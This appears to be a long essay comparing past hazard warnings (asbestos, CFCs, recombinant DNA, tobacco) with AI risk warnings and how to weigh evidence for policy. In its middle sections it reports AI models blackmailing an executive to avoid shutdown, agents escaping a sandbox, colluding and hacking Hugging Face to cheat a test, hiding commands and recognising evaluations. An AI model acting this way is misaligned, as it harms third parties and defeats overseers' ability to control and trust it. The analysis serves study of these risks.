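The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and starts again, so one atom can destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and people under a thinner layer would get more skin cancer.

Chemists could measure these reactions in the laboratory, and James Lovelock, a British scientist, had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. But nobody had yet observed the cycle in the stratosphere or detected a loss of ozone. Manufacturers asked for more research, and DuPont, the largest of them, pledged to stop production if the evidence justified it.

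The US government banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, four years after the paper. Canada, Sweden and Norway did much the same. Most of Europe did little, and production for other uses kept growing.

Meanwhile, American scientific panels kept revising their estimates of the eventual loss of ozone, from about 7% in 1976 to over 16% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. By then, a sensible observer could have concluded that the scare was fading.

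In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station each October had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions that take place on the surface of ice clouds in the extremely cold polar air. Chlorine was the cause, as Molina and Rowland had claimed, but the damage was far worse than they had predicted, and it came sooner and in a different place.

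In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, committing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators had set aside the findings about the Antarctic ozone hole because scientists had not yet settled its cause. Within weeks of the signing, aircraft measurements firmly linked the hole to chlorine, and later amendments turned the cut into a full phase-out.

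Governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after the warning that they could damage the ozone layer, though the United States banned most CFC spray cans after only four. The response to asbestos took much longer. Even so, the delay on CFCs was long enough for an ozone hole to form, and scientists expect it to last until about the 2060s.

### The scientists who stopped their own experiments

Four weeks after Molina and Rowland's paper, another warning appeared in *Science*. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague asked him what would happen if the bacteria got out, and he put the experiment off.

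In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including James Watson, asked biologists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from tumour viruses. They admitted that their concern rested on a judgement of potential risk, because hardly any data existed.

As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that grew stricter with the guessed level of risk. The safeguards combined sealed laboratories with weakened bacteria that could not live outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned the agreement into formal guidelines that banned a few experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment.

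In 1977, specialists in infectious disease argued that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to cause an epidemic, even with new genes. At a high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, researchers put the genes of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. Nobody has traced an outbreak to these laboratory strains.

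The warning was probably wrong about the early experiments, and the precaution hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to borrow a secure laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site, where they found that they had copied a rat's gene by mistake. A rival group at Genentech used DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way, and produced human insulin that summer. Watson later regretted signing the letter.

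The organisers at Asilomar also deliberately left out some topics, notably biological weapons. Their safeguards were meant to prevent accidents and would have done little against someone intending harm.

### Six warnings in one table

The table uses Clarke and Eddy's four levels. "High" always means more reason to act early. "Independence" means the warner has little to gain, and "delay" means how long the harm stays hidden.

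| Warning | Warner's knowledge | Independence | Mechanism shown | Harm seen | Delay | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, 1906 | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| CFCs, 1974 | High | High | Medium | Absent | High | High |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | High | High | Low | Absent | Medium | High |
| Chatbot harm to minors, 2026 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
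| AI-enabled cyberattack, 2026 | High | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Loss of control, 2026 | High | Medium | Low | Low | Unknown | High |

Asbestos gets a high score for harm because workers had died, even though nobody had counted the deaths properly. The mechanism was only partly known, because officials had seen the sharp particles but no one suspected cancer.

The CFC and recombinant DNA warnings look almost the same in the table, and the most useful difference between them is in the mechanism column. Molina and Rowland could cite measured reactions for nearly every step. Berg's group had to suppose that a foreign gene would work in a bacterium, that the bacterium would escape and settle in someone's gut, and that the person would then fall ill. Nobody had tested this sequence. The biologists score high for independence because the restrictions applied to their own work,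 though they also hoped to avoid rules written by other people.

The evidence on chatbots so far consists largely of individual tragedies. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company Character.AI, and in 2025 a couple in California sued OpenAI, both alleging that a chatbot had contributed to the suicide of a teenage son. Part of the known mechanism is that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which the companies have struggled to train out of them. It is much harder to tell how often this does serious damage, because unhappy teenagers may also be the ones most drawn to chatbots. A company can change its product quickly, but deaths are irreversible. "Medium" seems fair for both columns.

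The mechanism of a cyberattack is well understood, since attackers broke into networks long before they had AI. Warnings about AI-assisted attacks rate only medium for independence because some of the companies that issue them also sell defences. Victims can restore their systems, but a developer can't recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download.

People will argue most over the last row. Some steps towards loss of control have now occurred. For instance, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that models under test got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. But nobody has observed the later, catastrophic steps, in which an AI system gains power that people can't take back. Someone who thinks the early steps make the later ones likely could reasonably score the mechanism as medium.

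The warning about mobile phones, which proved mistaken, provides a check on the comparison. As of 2011 it would have scored high for the warners' knowledge, medium for harm seen and high for delay, but low for mechanism, because nobody knew how the radiation could cause a tumour. Both mistaken warnings therefore score low on mechanism, while asbestos and CFCs score medium. Four cases are far too few to prove a rule, but the pattern fits common sense, and it weakens the case for using CFCs as the precedent for loss of control of AI.

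### Where AI resembles the old hazards

Some of the people who know AI best are warning about it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, puts the chance that it wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams, a left-wing news site. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has also warned that people could lose control of it. Scientists working on recombinant DNA warned about their own field too. They were probably wrong, but they had stopped their own experiments first. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang gave no hint that Meta would slow down.

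Exposure is also rising quickly, as it was with CFCs in the early 1970s. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Wider use will do more harm if the product is harmful, but it will also produce more data, which should settle the chatbot question fairly soon if anyone collects them.

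The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two 2025 exercises that simulated a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. *Will there be warning shots*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that even a disaster might not prompt governments to act. It points out that the world did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after Covid, although nobody could rule out a laboratory leak as the cause of the pandemic. This evidence bears on the likely warning lag, not on whether the AI warnings are right.

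### Where the resemblance breaks down

Deane could point to sick workers, but nobody can point to victims of loss of control, the gravest danger in the warning about AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, would not destroy a tenth of the planet. There may be no small catastrophe before the big one. If so, the lack of victims is little evidence against the warning, because we would see none whether it was right or wrong. It is no evidence for the warning either, and it makes the warning harder to test.

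Another difference is that the hazard would be an intelligent agent. Unlike a chemical, an AI system might behave better while it is being tested. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, in which a system acts as its developers wish during testing and pursues other goals once it has the chance. A clean test result would then be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a chemical. Past cases are also a poor guide to the remedy, because a hazard like asbestos could not try to evade the measures used to control it. On the other hand, engineers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to monitor it.

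Experts also disagree about the mechanism. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, cites three large reviews of AI research as evidence that extinction scenarios are far from an expert consensus. It also reports that later analyses attributed the recent "rogue AI" incidents more to poor oversight and engineering, which companies can fix with known security practices, than to mysterious new abilities. The lack of consensus is a weak argument by itself, since experts disagreed about CFCs until the late 1980s. The engineering argument is stronger, but asbestos factories also had known methods of dust control, and Britain barely enforced them.

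### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against treating AI as a special hazard in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider even technologies as important as electricity and the internet "normal", because people adopted them gradually, adjusted their institutions as they went, and remained in charge.

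"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing AI methods from building useful products and from spreading those products through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned whole buildings around it. Many Americans had tried generative AI by August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

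If AI spreads slowly, regulators and users will have time to notice what goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a system may access. They argue that organisations give systems important work only after those systems have done well at lesser tasks. If a robot took "get paperclips as quickly as possible" so literally that it robbed a shop, its owners would stop using it before it could take over the world. They treat deceptive alignment as an engineering problem.

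In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may do great harm through inequality, surveillance or the concentration of power. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system works as built but against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They also reject attempts to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate one.

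They favour policies that build resilience, preparing society to withstand harm from any source. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for confining powerful AI to a few hands, because it concentrates power and creates a single point of failure. They applied this view to misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification, especially if they burden companies that did not commit the attack. Nuclear controls could target enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck, so a ban on the best models might gain only a few months. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and they came to be used mainly for defence.

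The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts much faster progress, replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, not cautious hospitals. It argues that AI companies, which face few rules and know the technology best, could use AI to speed up their own research long before the rest of the economy adapts. This is the central disagreement, because if progress inside a few companies can outpace the rest of the economy, the forty years that factories took to adjust to electricity have little bearing on loss of control.

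AI Futures Project also criticizes the idea of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a non-speculative risk, yet skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly chance of dying in one. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a pandemic was too uncertain to worry about because it depended on the virus spreading outside China as it had inside. The group thinks it is a mistake to respond to great uncertainty by acting as if you were certain of safety. Its members admit that Covid is one example that favours their argument, and that someone could cite the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet in reply.

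The two warnings of 1974 are a fairer test than either. Both risks were speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, since the true danger might have been zero and research could find out. In both cases, people imposed limited restrictions while they did the research, which confirmed one warning and showed that most of the fears behind the other were unfounded. So a risk being speculative is a good reason to do research and adopt measures that governments can later withdraw, but a poor reason to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree. They want governments to fund research on risks, require companies to report failures, and protect whistleblowers, whichever view of AI proves right.

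Other critics object to the reasoning about history. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. In a later clarification, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they never meant to trivialise the work of adapting to AI, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

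### A different precedent for each warning

Of the warnings about AI, the one about chatbots and minors most resembles the 1906 warning about asbestos. Both involve possible victims, a partly understood mechanism, and no proper count of those harmed. The main difference is latency, since researchers would not need forty years to compare heavy and light users of chatbots. Officials therefore have less excuse for not knowing. The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is not a reason to ignore this warning. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay for Jotwell notes that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI is already causing.

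None of the three past cases is a good match for AI-enabled cyberattack, because hardly anyone doubts how it would cause harm. Even Narayanan and Kapoor expect that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They and Thompson disagree about whether to restrict the tools or strengthen the targets, and the asbestos case doesn't show which is better.

The warning about losing control of AI most resembles the 1974 warning about recombinant DNA. In both cases, insiders raised the alarm about a harm that nobody could undo and that depended on an untested chain of steps. The precedent supports a short pause on the riskiest work while researchers test whether the danger is real, followed by looser rules if the results are reassuring. But the Fort Detrick researchers could test something very close to what people feared, by putting a tumour virus's genes inside gut bacteria and studying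 them in an animal that the virus infects. Researchers testing today's AI models are studying weaker systems than the ones the warning is about.

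## Judging evidence when there is no dose-response curve

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have no experiment like the one on mice at Fort Detrick, or table like the 1930 one on asbestos workers. They have other evidence, and its worth is easier to judge after seeing how scientists settle such questions for a chemical.

### How scientists establish that a substance does harm

A toxicologist gives several groups of animals different doses and records what share of each group falls ill. A graph of the results is called a dose-response curve. Regulators often take the highest dose that had no visible effect and divide it by 100 to set a daily limit for people. One factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others.

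Scientists can't poison people on purpose, so epidemiologists use cohort studies to follow people who are exposed anyway. In 1951 Richard Doll, who later studied the Rochdale asbestos workers, and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill wrote to British doctors to ask about their smoking, and about 40,000 replied. Over the next ten years, the annual death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smoking men, 0.57 for men who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 for those who smoked 25 or more, which was 32 times the rate for non-smokers.

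Even a curve like that could have another explanation, such as a gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. In a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. Textbooks often call them criteria, but Hill said that none was indispensable or conclusive.

### Hill's nine considerations and AI

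The table applies them to two of the warnings about AI.

| Consideration | Question | Chatbot harm to users | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among exposed people? | Yes, if someone counts | Only for misbehaviour in test runs |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places? | Yes, if others repeat the work | Partly, since several developers report similar incidents |
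| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular harm? | Weak, since distress has many causes | None |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Partly, since chat logs carry dates | Only for misbehaviour in test runs |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Yes, hours of use | Only for misbehaviour in test runs |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes | Experts dispute it |
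| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else is known? | Yes | Experts dispute it |
| Experiment | Does removing the cause reduce the harm? | Yes, some users could stop for a while | Only for misbehaviour in test runs |
| Analogy | Has something similar done similar harm? | Social media, itself in dispute | Nothing close |

The questions about chatbots are ordinary epidemiological ones, but researchers still have to answer them. It is difficult to establish whether the distress or the chatbot use came first. Chat logs would often show this, but the companies hold them.

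Evidence about loss of control is harder to judge because estimating a rate of harm requires many separate people, some exposed and some not. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, everyone would be exposed together, leaving no group for comparison.

Researchers partly get round this by studying runs of a model instead of people. They can run the same model a thousand times, change one condition and count how often it cheats. These are experiments, with better controls than Doll and Hill had. But they measure cheating on a test, and only theory connects that to a catastrophe.

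### Tests and trials since 2025

A capability test measures what a model can do. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that would make the model refuse, because they want to know its full ability.

In a behaviour test, researchers observe what a model does when it has a choice. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had designed the story to leave the models few other options, and they knew of no case of such behaviour in real use.

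Uplift trials come closest to the methods of medicine. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The margin of error ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI lowering a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubling them.

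METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks in early 2025. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but when METR tried to repeat the trial with newer ones, many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when nearly everybody is exposed, because a comparison group is hard to find.

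### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that it did not plan to release. Each agent (a copy of a model working on a task by itself) was supposed to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the open internet.

On 8 July some agents discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most did not take part.

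The agents got out through an unknown flaw in the software store. They found login details exposed online and, between 11 and 13 July, used these and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's working systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents did this to pass a test. ExploitGym has 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of them probably impossible, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never installed such a check. OpenAI and the investigators agree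 that the agents were trying to cheat, but OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions online, while the investigators think the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI had earlier signs of this. In May, agents in training were already leaving notes in the software store and trying to reach the internet through it, and an internal team noticed around 26 May. On 27 June an alarm went off, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, while the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand what the message board meant. They connected their agents to the break-in on 20 July, 55 days after the team's observation in May. That lag was very short compared with the one for asbestos, but it gave the agents enough time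 to find another way out.

The incident also produced something like a dose-response curve. The longer OpenAI let a model work on a problem, the more likely the model was to join the message board. When OpenAI reviewed one training run, it found that the model had probed its surroundings without permission more often as training went on, partly because the probing sometimes earned a reward.

### Warning of loss of control, or engineering failure

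On the milder reading, OpenAI secured the sandbox poorly and ignored its own alarms. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, stresses the gaps in monitoring and governance. The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times adds that recent AI-enabled hacking has used familiar methods, but faster or with more skill. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

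OpenAI has some experimental evidence for this view. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI's automatic review system, which was not running during the July tests, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

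The more alarming reading is about what the models had learned. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its makers' intentions) as of security. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that the break-in followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. He says the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. One of the three outside investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last.

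Those two missing things are most of what makes a takeover frightening, so the incident is weak evidence that AI systems will seek power. It is strong evidence that capable agents may cooperate to break rules when training rewards cheating, even after noting in their reasoning that the attack is outside their task, and that a leading developer can overlook this for weeks.

If poor safeguards were the cause, as the engineering reading holds, break-ins should become rarer as companies improve them, even as the models become more capable. It is too early to tell whether this is happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, but those disclosures came within weeks of the attack and so can't show whether the repairs work. The Bloomberg editorial, which argues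 for calm, notes that OpenAI has since withheld its latest model over safety concerns.

METR wants outside researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include whether particular training runs taught the behaviour, whether the planned fixes would address the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last question matters most for choosing between the interpretations, and nobody has answered it.

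### How test results mislead in both directions

A test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's hundredfold difference shows how much test results depend on whether testers have removed the safeguards. Lynch and colleagues designed their blackmail scenario to draw out bad behavior, and few office assistants will face one like it. Capability tests exaggerate the danger in another way. Models had scored well on written biology questions before the trial in which novices gained so little from using them.

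Clean results can also mislead because serious failures may be rare. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. If each flight has a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights is (1 − *p*)⁹. That stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 28%, so nine successes can't rule out a disaster rate of one in four. A thousand clean runs of an AI model would lower that 28% limit to about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

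That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. Recognizing a test can change the result. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the blackmail story was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that the story was a test.

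A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes an Anthropic model that hacked another company while wrongly reasoning that it was in a simulation. So good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use, and a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation may do damage it would otherwise have avoided.

Finally, models can tamper with the records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. All the disguises METR saw were small, but the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

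### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks and about which safeguards work arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report adds that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise that they are being tested.

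Regulators of asbestos faced a similar problem, but asbestos fibres were the same in 1960 as in 1930, so each study added to the last. The laboratory trial of novices tested models from the middle of 2025, so a government in late 2026 can't learn from it how much current models would help the same novices. Evidence about AI goes out of date, and a regulator who waits for a large, careful study may find that hardly anyone still uses the products it tested.

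### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Many people accept the dilemma and still prefer to wait. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with ordinary computers. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani were more moderate, wanting strong evidence before governments adopted any "highly committal" policy.

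Casper and colleagues think that requiring evidence of harm before regulating AI can be self-defeating, because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. A government that waits for measurements will also neglect harms that are hard to measure.

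Casper and colleagues also argue that calls for more evidence are an old delaying tactic. They print three unattributed statements about acting on uncertain science and invite readers to guess the speakers. The speakers are a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a group of members of Congress writing about the California bill, and Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change in 1990. The statements are hard to tell apart. But people would also call for more evidence if a warning were false, just as companies would also deny it, so the resemblance proves little. Casper and colleagues' complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger, because they found that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose.

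Those who want to tie policy to demonstrated harm can reasonably reply that weak evidence produces bad rules. A regulator who doesn't know how a harm comes about has to guess which activity to restrict. Many proposals for AI apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which Casper and colleagues admit can be a poor guide to danger. Similarly, a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

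Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a certain use. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess the risks and report serious incidents. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence. Their proposed registration rule would also cover models that a company uses only internally. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 process measures they recommend, and the US and Britain one each.

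This is a good argument, and it removes much of the disagreement. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Science* that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, which is close to what Casper and colleagues want. Process rules do take up developers' time, and developers fear that governments will use the information the rules produce to justify stricter ones later. Casper and colleagues reply that if the information persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended.

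The two sides still disagree about substantive limits, and Hill's lecture offers some help. He thought the amount of evidence required should depend on the decision. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, since a mistake would do little lasting harm to patients or the manufacturer. He wanted fair evidence before a factory replaced a suspected carcinogen, and very strong evidence before anyone made the public give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they disliked at home. By that standard, a company could suspend a risky test on slight evidence, but a ban on training more capable models would need much more.

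### Whether the proof will come too late

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and now holds the same post at Resolution, a research organisation. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that AI smarter than people kills everyone at about 50%. He uses the figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, to stress that basic disputes about AI safety remain open. He wants a pause now because he expects those disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course.

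According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, Irving thinks an AI system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning with other agents. The July agents hacked, planned together, and concealed some of their actions from the software they expected to grade them. They showed three of the four skills in a weak form, left a long written record and killed nobody, which gives some support to people who expect failures to appear gradually.

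Irving could reply that his worry goes beyond skills. People can usually judge whether a model's work is good and correct it now, but he expects that once models pass human ability, their own judgements will increasingly shape how developers train the next ones. Evidence about whether those models are safe would then come largely from the models themselves. Christiano's worry is more practical. He doubts that the companies' methods of assessing risk are mature enough to detect when things begin to go wrong, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz.

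*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people might draw the wrong lesson even from a clear disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say the real danger was bad users and that they needed a better model to defend against them. The book's online supplement contrasts AI companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the fatal Apollo 1 fire to its probable source in the wiring and went on to land six crews on the moon. OpenAI's investigation falls somewhere between the two. Within about six weeks, it identified training rewards that had encouraged the agents' behaviour, but it did not explain what had changed inside the model.

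Others expect a disaster that would make the danger unmistakable. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security firm Gladstone AI, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that they expect a deadly AI incident, after which the American and Chinese leaders would negotiate directly. One of their examples is a month-long power cut that kills two million people. On that view, the evidence would come in time to save humanity, but only after many people had died.

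Irving is probably right about the last step, because nobody can observe how people would fare against a system more capable than they are until one exists. The gradual view is more convincing for the earlier steps. Evidence about those steps is already arriving quickly, although OpenAI's 55 days show that people may not recognise it at the time.

But open disputes about AI safety don't make catastrophe as likely as not. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, looks at the same disputes and tells Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that he puts extinction by AI in the same category as an alien landing. His confidence is no better supported than Irving's coin flip, since he too is guessing about systems that don't exist.

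Some future evidence could still sway both of them. In its review of the July incident, OpenAI found many attempts to fool the automatic graders but little sign that the models had tried to deceive human reviewers. If agents in a later incident hide their work from their human supervisors while the normal safeguards are on, it will be much harder to attribute their behavior to the sandbox.

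## Checking who controls the evidence of risk

Most of what outsiders know about the break-in at Hugging Face comes from OpenAI's reports or from the three outside investigators the company let in. Hugging Face could see the attack but didn't have the transcripts that explain it. A company that holds the evidence about its own product can mislead people without telling many lies. Makers of cigarettes and leaded petrol did this for decades, and enough has since come out to show how.

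### How the cigarette companies did it

Two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a leading American medical journal published stronger evidence in 1950. By the end of 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies were worried enough to consult John Hill, who ran a big public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, because they could use it to sow doubt.

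On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies published an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They said they did not believe their products were harmful and promised to put people's health above every other business consideration. They also pledged money for research, to be distributed by a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee (later the Council for Tobacco Research). A smoker could reasonably conclude that it was still an open question whether cigarettes were harmful, and that good scientists were working on it.

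*Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Lisa Bero's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection, uses the companies' internal papers to show the committee's purpose. In 1978 the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson told his chairman that the committee had begun as a public relations effort, and that the research also helped to find friendly witnesses for lawsuits. In the 1950s, internal memos at British American Tobacco used the code word "zephyr" for cancer.

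The Council had a board of respected scientists, but from 1966 the companies' lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 it gave at least $14.6 million to "special projects". Law firms also paid directly for studies of whether genes, stress or a low-protein diet might explain smokers' illnesses. Those were fair questions, but the companies had an interest in keeping them open.

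Lawyers could also claim legal privilege over scientific reports to keep them out of court. In 1986 a Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that British American Tobacco, the parent company, should stop producing research abroad that would help people suing the firm.

In 1981 a Japanese study found more lung cancer among people exposed to other people's smoke, and the tobacco industry secretly arranged a rival study in Japan. A law firm managed the project and wrote progress reports. The published paper listed an industry consultant as its only author. Dr Yano, one of the Japanese scientists on the project, didn't know it had been published. He had kept the original data, and when he analysed all of it about ten years later, he reached a different conclusion.

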